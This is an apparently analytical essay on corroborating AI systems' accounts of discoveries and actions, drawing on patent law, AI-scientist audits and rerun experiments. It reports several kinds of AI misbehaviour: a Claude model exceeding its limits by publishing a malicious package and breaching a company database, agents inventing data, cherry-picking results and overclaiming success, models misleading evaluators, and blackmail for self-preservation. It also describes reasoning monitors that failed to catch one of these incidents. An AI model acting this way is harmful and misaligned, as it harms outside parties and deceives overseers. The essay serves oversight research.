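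Outsiders also cannot confirm the claim that the model worked without human help. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* attributes the result to "a straightforward query to a chatbot". According to OpenAI's paper, the model's answer first went to an AI grading system, and people examined it only after that system had reported high confidence. The mathematicians checked the proof, but they were not present when the model ran, so their statements that it worked alone are no stronger as evidence than OpenAI's.

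### Ten problems that were already solved

An earlier claim about Erdős problems, made in October 2025, had shown that people can be badly wrong about where a valid solution came from. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to ten (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to Smithsonian magazine, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that his website listed the problems as open only because he personally did not know of a solution.

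Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but Weil's claim about the process was false. The ten correct answers could not support that claim. The publications could refute it because they existed before the model ran and did not depend on its output or the company's statements.

A similar search supports the claim that the unit distance result was new. Several of the nine mathematicians know the problem or the relevant number theory well, and they found earlier uses of the ingredients but no earlier disproof. Sawin told Gizmodo that, as far as anyone can tell, humans had not come up with the idea. This is good evidence that the model did not copy the whole proof from a published source, but it doesn't rule out an unpublished source or show how much of the approach came from work on related problems in the model's training data.

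### An additive that the system doubted

Four weeks after the unit distance announcement, OpenAI reported a chemistry discovery whose records include thousands of experiments as well as text. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Molecule.one's Maria, an AI system with an automated laboratory. The reaction was Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a boronic acid to a nitrogen compound. It works poorly when the nitrogen compound is a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule common in medicines. In the project's experiments, adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, raised the average yield from 16.6 to 25.2 percent and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 percent from 15.6 to 37.5 percent.

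Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues published the project's results in a preprint, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. In the first round they ran 5,088 tiny reactions, testing 53 sets of conditions on 96 pairs of starting materials. They compared ten oxidants. At one copper level, yields averaged 12.2 percent without an added oxidant and 19.6 percent with TEMPO. Most of the other oxidants lowered the yield or made no significant difference. The team refined the conditions in a second round of 4,992 reactions. Chemists also tested 14 pairs by hand at a larger scale, most with boronic acids that were not in the screening, and TEMPO helped in 11.

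OpenAI also released *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, which covers the reasoning that led to the experiments. In an intermediate plan, GPT-5.4 includes TEMPO in one of ten sets of conditions and calls it "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". This means it proposed using TEMPO to learn how the reaction works, without expecting it to raise the yield. It later notes that TEMPO has little precedent in this kind of reaction.

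Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, acknowledges the doubt. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, he calls the discovery "engineered serendipity" and explains that the system could test an unlikely candidate because experiments were cheap. Other accounts of the same work present TEMPO more favourably.

| Account | How it describes TEMPO before the experiments |
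|---|---|
| Rewritten trace, intermediate plan | An uncertain probe, not expected to raise the yield |
| Jastrzębski's essay | Initially doubted, tested because many experiments were possible |
| OpenAI's announcement | An oxidant that GPT-5.4 suggested could improve the reaction |
| Preprint's introduction | "A promising candidate" |

These descriptions may refer to different moments. The intermediate plan comes from the middle of the process, and OpenAI describes the final proposal as one to add oxidants such as TEMPO, so the system may have come to rate the idea more highly before the first experiment. Still, the preprint's introduction says only that an unspecified "we" asked whether mild oxidants could help, and that TEMPO was selected because its chemistry looked suitable. The introduction does not mention the system's doubt, and neither it nor the abstract mentions GPT-5.4.

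In the introduction, the team also asks whether such additives could reduce the breakdown of the boronic acid, and the experiments suggested that TEMPO does. An introduction written after the experiments cannot show whether the team had this question beforehand or came up with it only once the results were in, as Kozlov and Stuart describe.

Jastrzębski goes further and says that with fewer experiments, the system would probably have given TEMPO a lower priority and never made the discovery. The trace makes this plausible, since TEMPO was only a small part of a plan for 5,000 reactions, but nobody has tested it by running the system with fewer experiments. The laboratory results are much firmer evidence for a different claim, that the experiments revealed TEMPO's effect, because they record what happened in each reaction regardless of what GPT-5.4 had predicted.

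### Where the chemists steered

The chemistry trace marks where people intervened, unlike the unit distance summary. Chemists first asked GPT-5.4 to consider whether a general strategy could improve a class of reactions. In the first phase, the system looked at greener solvents and then at boric acid as an additive. It set sulfonamides aside because they seemed likely to complicate the analysis, but returned to them later in that phase after finding a study of 3,904 reactions that showed how unreliable they were. This supports OpenAI's statement that the model chose sulfonamides independently, if the rewriter put the steps in the right order.

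The chemists then read the highest-ranked proposals and asked the system to keep the same starting materials but explore different reaction conditions. The plan that includes TEMPO comes after that request. The chemists did not suggest TEMPO, as far as the records show, but they directed the system towards that kind of change. They also chose which proposals went forward at the end of each phase.

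GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists picked four for the laboratory. They also helped prepare materials and made small corrections to the experimental plans, the largest of which was to avoid a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. OpenAI calls the work "near-autonomous" because of the chemists' involvement. It reports that the experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved the third, so readers know how many of the tested proposals failed, but not how the chemists' choices compared with those the system would have made alone.

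The trace includes only the line of reasoning that led to the TEMPO proposal. Its steps have headings, such as "Returning to ligand control with sharper falsification", that only someone who knew where the passage was going could have written. The headings make the work easier to follow, but they may also make it look more directed than it was at the time.

Jastrzębski says the trace shows how the system generated and revised its ideas, and he finds its style of reasoning human-like. He may be right that the system connected distant fields and changed course when a plan looked impractical, because an editor would have had to invent whole episodes to create that impression. But the human-like style may come from the editing, since rewriting a text for human readers is likely to make it sound more human.

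<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the Riemann hypothesis case (Alpöge with Claude, November 2026) is missing from this section. None of the pages supplied covers the proof, Alpöge's account of it or how others judged his share, and the remit requires works to be read before they are reported. -->

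## How courts, investigators and auditors corroborate first-person accounts

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statements about the unit distance proof against the raw chain of thought, so they have to decide how far to trust the company. American courts have faced the same problem with inventors for more than a century. Under the law that applied to patent applications filed before March 2013, a patent generally belonged to whoever had made the invention first, even if a rival filed sooner. A late filer could win by proving an earlier date of conception, when the inventor had the complete idea in mind, and steady work since then. Often the only person who could testify to that date stood to gain from an early one.

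The courts therefore ruled that inventors cannot prove such a date by their own testimony alone. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, explained why. It quoted an 1897 ruling that accepting an inventor's unsupported word would offer "great temptation to perjury" and leave the other side almost no way to rebut it. The court added that, over time, even honest witnesses can convince themselves that they conceived a valuable invention. The rule therefore guards against honest mistakes as well as lies. Dunbar's postdoctoral researcher had no patent at stake, yet he forgot his colleagues' contributions within a week.

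### Price's drawing

In 1985 Dale Symsek and Nancy Regelin, engineers at U.S. Steel, applied for a patent on a system that reuses waste heat from furnaces. Exhaust gas heats a liquid, which then warms the gases going into the burners. Blast furnaces run in cycles, so the temperature of the liquid swings widely. Symsek and Regelin evened out the swings by adding a reservoir on the hot side of the circuit that held more liquid than the rest of the circuit. After they received the patent, Richard Price filed an application that copied its claims to force a contest. He argued that he had conceived the system first and that Symsek had got it from him.

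The patent office's appeals board found that Symsek had conceived the system by early February 1983. To show that he had conceived it earlier, Price produced a drawing dated 20 March 1982. Christine Cargnoni Price, the corporate secretary of Price Industries, declared that the company regularly kept such drawings and that she recalled seeing this one on or around that date. The board found this insufficient because she had not attributed the drawing to Price or shown that she understood it, and because only Price had testified that it showed a reservoir of the right size in the right place.

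The Federal Circuit held that the board had required too much proof. The board could judge for itself what the drawing showed, so only the date needed a witness, and that witness did not have to understand heat exchangers. The court also told the board to consider all the evidence together, because several pieces might prove the point even if none could do so alone. It replaced the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, with "clear and convincing evidence", which must show that a claim is highly probable.

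The court sent the case back without deciding who the inventor was. It instructed the board to consider, among other things, the testimony of two engineers from Symsek's division, who thought it unfair for U.S. Steel to patent a process that Price had developed. Their statements went against the company's claim, so they were harder to dismiss than the declaration of a secretary at Price's firm.

### Evidence that depends on the inventor

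Courts assess corroboration by a "rule of reason", which means weighing all the relevant evidence to judge whether the inventor's story is credible. *Price v. Symsek* lists eight factors:

- the delay between the event and the trial
- the witnesses' interest in the outcome
- anything that contradicts or discredits the testimony
- corroboration
- how well the witnesses knew the details of the invention
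- how improbable the earlier invention was, given the state of the field
- the invention's impact on its industry
- the relationship between the witness and the alleged inventor

The secretary does poorly on several of these because she worked for Price's company and was recalling a drawing from more than five years before.

The rule is flexible, but corroboration may not depend solely on the inventor. The law firm Finnegan describes how the company Apator failed this test in 2018. Apator produced several drawings and emails that the inventor had sent before the critical date. The emails mentioned attachments without naming them, and only the inventor's declaration identified the drawings as those attachments. The emails were reliably dated, but they proved only that he had sent something. A year later, another company, Kolcraft, relied on undated exhibits. IPWatchdog's *Deposition of Inventor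 Insufficient to Corroborate Inventor Testimony of Prior Conception* (2019) reports that Kolcraft called the exhibits self-explanatory, but the only evidence of when they were made was the inventors' own testimony. OpenAI's rewritten summary has a similar weakness, since only OpenAI vouches for it.

The Federal Circuit does not require a wholly independent source to corroborate every point, and has called such a standard impossible. In a concurring opinion reproduced in Cetient's *Sandt Technology Ltd v Resco Metal and Plastics Corporation*, Judge Dyk warned that even when an inventor's testimony has enough corroboration, a court often cannot decide the case without a trial unless it also finds the inventor credible.

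Judges have disagreed about whose testimony needs corroboration. In January 1999, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the court applied the rule only to inventors with a stake in the case, reasoning that it exists to offset an inventor's self-interest. Less than six months later, another ruling extended it to anyone whose testimony is offered to invalidate a patent. The broader rule makes more sense if honest mistakes are also a concern, because people with nothing to gain make them too. It would also be easier to apply to an AI system, since nobody would have to establish whether the system stood to gain from its account.

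The date of conception matters much less for newer patents, which generally go to the first inventor to file, but the corroboration rule still applies to disputes under the older law. In a 2023 case between the medical device makers Medtronic and Teleflex (text on FindLaw), the court repeated that inventors' declarations need corroboration. Shearman & Sterling's *The Federal Circuit Affirms Patentability Of Teleflex Patents And Confirms Low Bar* reports that documents and testimony from people other than the inventors were enough.

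### Auditing AI scientists

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what records add when an AI system does the research and writes the paper. It tests two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures of success, and running many experiments and reporting whichever did best on the test. The last fault resembles Millikan's selection of oil drops.

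To prevent the systems from relying on memorised answers, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which they had to work out the hidden rule that separates acceptable strings of coloured shapes from unacceptable ones. In the leakage test, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the correct answers in the test data, so a system that had not seen those answers could score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs, although it had not seen the answers. Luo and colleagues found that in those runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up new data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither resulting paper disclosed it.

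A reader who knows the limit can see from an impossible score that something is wrong, much as Donahue could from recalculating Kepler's table. But Luo and colleagues needed the records to distinguish peeking from invented data.

They tested whether each system selected experiments by their test scores, giving it five completed experiments to choose from. In one condition, they switched the test scores so that the experiment with the best results in training and validation (the checks made during development) had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before, but The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 31.5 percent of trials, down from 82 percent, and the one with the worst training and validation results in 49 percent, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices also shifted, but less. A paper about the chosen experiment could be accurate and still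 mislead readers who did not know about the other four.

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the shares of faulty and sound projects that the auditor flagged.

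| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Likelihood ratio of a flag, paper alone | Likelihood ratio of a flag, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Misusing measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 1.1 | 2.6 |

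With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than guess. The logs and code helped considerably, but the auditor still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, a flag would raise the probability of a fault only to about 22 percent, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 3 percent.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. Leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they altered the code and edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of the fault. Leakage was also the fault the auditor detected best. Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

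### What Claude said it believed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

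Anthropic first said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It based this on the chain of thought, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The record of the model's actions was not in doubt, but Anthropic had been wrong to accept the model's reason for them.

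Investigators later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. It could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but interpreted them differently during the task.

The investigators also added signs that the target was real to the transcript, just before the point where the model committed to uploading the package, and reran the model from there. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had acted only because it was confident that everything was simulated, reducing that confidence should have made it act less often. A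 line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's stated belief that everything was simulated therefore made some difference, but it does not explain why the model carried on when it had good reason to doubt that belief.

The same method supported another model's account. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its assumption about permission probably did influence its behaviour.

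Questioning Mythos 5 gave less stable results. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and asking only once could have produced either a yes or a no. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure was about 15 percent. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the investigators presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 percent otherwise.

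Anthropic nevertheless trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Caution about the newer methods is reasonable, since their results are sensitive to how researchers carry them out. But the chain of thought and follow-up answers are reliable only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, and the July mistake came from relying on one of them.

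A model's reasoning can also persuade an auditor who reads it alongside the model's actions. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

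### What a log leaves out

In an agent's log, the software around the model usually records the model's commands, their results and their order, while the model writes the reasoning in between. Only the software's entries can corroborate what the model reports about its actions. When Agent Laboratory made up a dataset, it logged the reason as faster training or prototyping. The code confirms that it created the data, but the reason is still the system's own account, even though it appears in a working record.

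Some causes do not show up in the log of any single run. When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. They had shuffled the list each time, so the system was usually choosing datasets by their position rather than their merits. Position influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in a similar way. A single log would show which datasets the system picked, and perhaps a sensible reason, but the pattern appeared only over hundreds of runs.

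A log is also only as trustworthy as the way it is kept. Luo and colleagues could edit their logs to fit the faults they planted, and a system able to write to its own log could edit it too. Price's drawing was more convincing because his company regularly kept such drawings and somebody else remembered seeing it. The equivalent safeguard for a log is a copy that the system cannot change, made during the work.

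Investigators can miss evidence even when the records are complete. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no other case as serious. When Claude checks Claude, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model under review, though Mythos 5 judged the evidence much better when it was not in the middle of the task.

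### Who can see the records

In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic published its best evidence, the transcript, so that others could analyse it. It disclosed less in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a later report on milder incidents. The report describes four kinds of action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details of each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Ordinary readers therefore cannot check the descriptions, but the government agencies involved can compare what Anthropic told them with their own website records.

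An outside body can also produce the records itself. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 and reported in August 2026 that the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. The public therefore did not depend on the developer to learn of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside a separate independent report, identifies such actions in nine of 43 runs.

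More often the records belong to the company, and outside evaluators see only what it agrees to show them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts of the company's report and other non-public evidence obtained in writing and verbally. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of this material was Anthropic's own descriptions, which helped METR test the company's argument but offered limited independent corroboration.

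In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require the removal of some sensitive information. A separate agreement on the cybersecurity incidents gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

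METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can matter. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, so METR could compare what staff said with the company's records. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to keep out confidential information that could help competing developers.

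Redaction on this scale was avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Its November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the published evidence is incomplete. But they have to accept an independent witness's description of the evidence they can't see, whereas the board in Price's case could look at the drawing and decide what it showed. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have drawn different conclusions from it.

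<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: three items in the remit are missing because none of the pages supplied covers them: the patent office's current guidance on inventions made with AI, Transluce's 2025 study, and OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements with outside assessors. The page for Anthropic's October 9 report also does not reach the records its investigators used. -->

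## Whether the findings about scientists carry over to AI systems

Kepler's table and Millikan's oil drops might persuade someone to distrust any AI system's story of how it found a proof. But Kepler and Millikan were people, and it takes an argument to get from them to machines. It would run roughly as follows:

1. Scientists' accounts of discovery are often reconstructions.
2. What produces reconstruction is limited access to one's own thinking, fading memory, the conventions of the genre, and the wish to persuade or take credit.
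3. AI systems are subject to the same causes or to equivalent ones.
4. So nobody should take their accounts as evidence of process without corroboration.

### The evidence from scientists

The claim that scientists often give wrong accounts of their discoveries holds for the cases historians have checked, but without a base rate nobody knows how common such accounts are. The argument requires only that capable scientists have given wrong accounts that readers could not detect. Kepler's table, for example, went unchallenged for nearly four centuries.

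Of the four causes, limited access has the strongest evidence, because Maier and the researchers who swapped photographs knew the facts that people then got wrong. Part of the evidence for fading memory is Dunbar's researcher, who forgot his colleagues' part in a discovery within a week. For convention and persuasion, historians compare documents with what their writers stood to gain, and they can seldom separate one cause from another. Darwin may have written that he worked without a theory because he had forgotten the theory, because good scientists were supposed to work that way, or because he wanted to look cautious.

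This uncertainty matters because some of the causes carry over to AI systems better than others. If most reconstruction came from forgetting, an AI system with a complete log would hardly have the problem.

### Which causes AI systems share

Models have limited access to their own workings, as Claude's story about carrying the 1 suggests, though training can improve that access. Their memory also fails differently from a person's. A model can reread its earlier text exactly, but only while the text stays in its context. On long tasks, the software around an agent may replace older parts of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) compares agents working from a new summary with agents that kept more of the original history, at 590 compaction points. An agent that explains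 a discovery after compaction cannot report a false start that the summary left out.

An AI system can misreport its work without wanting credit. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, which is close to what Millikan did. They disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. Forgetting does not explain this, because their transcripts showed that they were aware of the selection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that one agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified.

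Researchers can also count such mismatches, which historians have not managed to do for scientists. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited their own research system for claims that did not match the sources, code or experiments behind them. Mismatch rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 percent, and three other systems did worse in every comparison. These figures cover what a system read and ran, but not why it had an idea.

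### Stories learned from other stories

Scientists reconstruct their discoveries partly from how such stories usually go, and models probably do this more. A scientist writing a memoir was also present for the work, but a model that has only a finished proof in front of it has little else to base its account on. Models learn these stories from human writing, which presumably includes far more papers and memoirs than notebooks, so many of their examples are themselves reconstructions.

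In the invented case, the system replied that a stuck induction had led it to a lemma from another field. This is a familiar plot, so a system could easily produce it without any memory of the work, although the reply could still be true because real discoveries sometimes happen this way. Researchers could measure how easily a model produces such stories by giving it proofs that a program had found by brute force, telling the model that it had found them itself, and counting how often it described an insight.

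Training can also reward an explanation for being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect stand-in for human judgement learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators generally found these models' explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". The first models' persuasiveness therefore seems to have come largely from their reward. The experiment used older models and explanations of answers, not accounts of discoveries, but the same incentive would apply to any account that graders score.

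OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that training leaves a model free to write what it likes on the way to a rewarded answer, so a chain of thought should be less exposed to this pressure. That holds only if nobody grades the reasoning, and companies have sometimes graded it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the programs that scored some recent OpenAI models in training had access to the models' chains of thought. The same happened in 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The review also weighs evidence that the accident at OpenAI did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, so a grader's access to a chain of thought does not by itself show that the chain of thought is misleading.

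### Where AI systems have the advantage

Unlike Kepler's letters, which described his thinking, a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cite two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) when it read a stronger model's chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring* leaves open whether chains of thought are complete, but concludes that they are "not devoid of signal".

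A model may still write out some of its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares what a reader would predict from the reasoning so far with what a probe can predict from the model's activations. If the probe can already predict the final answer and the reader can't, the text is behind the computation, and an "Aha!" written at that point may not mark a discovery. Du and colleagues found that when a small Qwen model answered correctly, it had often been likely to do so from the first step. When the model reasoned at length, 61 percent of its responses were on course for the right answer throughout, compared with 24 percent when it did not. This is much less of a concern for a hard open problem, since a model is unlikely to have the solution before it starts.

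Complete logs would remove most of the problem of forgetting. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing AI scientists' full reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can analyse them. But someone still has to read the logs, and this can take nearly as much effort as the original research. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), that was the case for evaluators of one AI scientist, who spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what it had optimised. Companies may also keep logs private. Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, not the original output.

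### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion doesn't follow if it means that an uncorroborated account is no evidence at all. An account is no evidence only when its likelihood ratio is exactly one, and in the planted-hint tests the ratio was well above one when a model mentioned a hint. The four causes can lower the ratio without bringing it down to one. They also affect some claims more than others. A system that can reread its log can check which file it opened, but it may have no way to find out what led it to an idea.

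The premises do support the more modest claim that such accounts are usually weak evidence, especially about causes and when the system no longer has the record. They also support a rule like the one in patent law, under which an overseer would consider a system's account but not rely on it alone when a mistake would be serious.

### Running the discovery again

An investigator can restore an AI system to the moment before the step that was decisive according to its account, run it many times with that step removed or blocked and many times with it in place, and compare the success rates. Historians cannot do the same with Darwin to see whether he would still have arrived at natural selection without Malthus's essay in September 1838.

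Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history needs this kind of test. They cite a study of failed agent runs in which poor verification, one supposed cause of failure, was also common in successful runs.

Researchers already do this with single sentences of reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) runs a model 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compares the results. It leaves out reruns that replace the sentence with one of similar meaning, because they cannot show what the original contributed.

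Du and colleagues reran models 50 times from each step of their reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for a mistake. The first check made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer. The second found a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent, though the two passages read much alike. In the small model they studied most, only 1.8 percent of steps had a clear effect. They then trained other models to pick out those steps from the text. Of these models' highest-ranked picks, 55 to 60 percent were right when the answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent when it was correct. Even a reader with the genuine chain of thought may therefore be unable to tell which step led to a success.

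The same approach can test a stated motive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where they resort to blackmail and often write that they must protect themselves. Resampling removed these sentences within about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. Writing down the motive therefore had little effect on the decision, but a tendency towards self-preservation could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

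### An invented example

Suppose an overseer saves the state of the system in the invented case just before it uses the lemma, then reruns it from there. Suppose also that the system completes the proof in 40 of 100 reruns with the lemma available and in 5 of 100 with it blocked.

The gap is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 46, so chance is a poor explanation. If about 5 runs in 100 succeed without the lemma, at most about 5 of the 40 successes would have happened anyway. The other 35, or 88 percent, depended on it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes whether a step is required for the correct answer from whether the reasoning is enough to produce it. In this example, the lemma is close to necessary but far from enough, since 60 runs had it and failed.

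This supports the claim that the lemma was important, but not the claim that the system turned to it because the induction failed. To test the second claim, the overseer would have to rerun the system from an earlier point, with and without the failed induction. If the system turned to the lemma in 70 of 100 runs with the failure and 68 of 100 without it, the failure made little or no difference and the stated cause would be doubtful.

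The test would not rule out copying either. If the system had copied the proof from a file, blocking the lemma would break the copied proof too, and the success rate could fall just as far. The overseer would have to remove the file instead. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search results by deleting one of the ten documents an agent received and replaying the run from that point.

A source in the training data is harder to remove. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model forget a known result, along with its supporting lemmas and paraphrases, and then testing whether the model can derive the result again. Yang reports no experiment, and an investigator would have to show that the procedure had removed the result without damaging the skills needed to derive it.

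### What can mislead the test

The main difficulty is that a system may reach the same result another way when an idea is blocked. If blocking the lemma lowered the success rate only from 40 to 38 percent, the original run might still have depended on it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can often recover the correct answer from other steps after researchers alter an important one. Blocked ideas can also reappear, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They found that planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects once removed. A large drop in the success rate is therefore stronger evidence for an account than a small drop is against it.

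There may also be no single decisive step to find. Macar and colleagues took reasoning influenced by an unmentioned hint and put longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, as many slightly biased steps added up. Removing one step at a time could miss such an influence.

Blocking a step can give misleading results. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so a changed answer need not mean that the deleted words mattered. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had little effect on decisions, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model might have written itself had much larger effects. An investigator who replaces a step with text the model would be unlikely to write may therefore underestimate how much that step mattered.

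*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses part of this with a placebo. Its benchmark restores a failed agent to an earlier state, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then subtracts the success rate of reruns that repeat the original action, since some agents recover on a second try anyway. In the invented example, a useful placebo would be to block a similar lemma that the proof does not use. If that cut the success rate from 40 to 25 percent, only 20 points of the 35-point drop would be specific to the decisive lemma. Canale and Soulis also caution that replacing an action can repair a run even if that action was not the earliest cause of the failure.

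Restoring the system exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of the 24 cases, depending on how often the environment's tools failed. They differed because the snapshots had not saved the position of the random-number generator. When the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original run.

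The effects of small changes also spread quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), when researchers removed a web agent's chosen action, the agent chose the same next action in the original and altered runs only 28 percent of the time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids full reruns partly for this reason and compares only the agent's next decision. This takes less computation and isolates the change's effect better, but it cannot show whether the change would have prevented the discovery.

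For a rare discovery, 100 runs may be too few. If the system succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 runs have a 37 percent chance of producing no successes, even with nothing blocked. Starting the reruns from a later point in the successful run would raise the success rate, but it would test only what came after that point. The reruns also have to use the original version of the model, without access to the published result.

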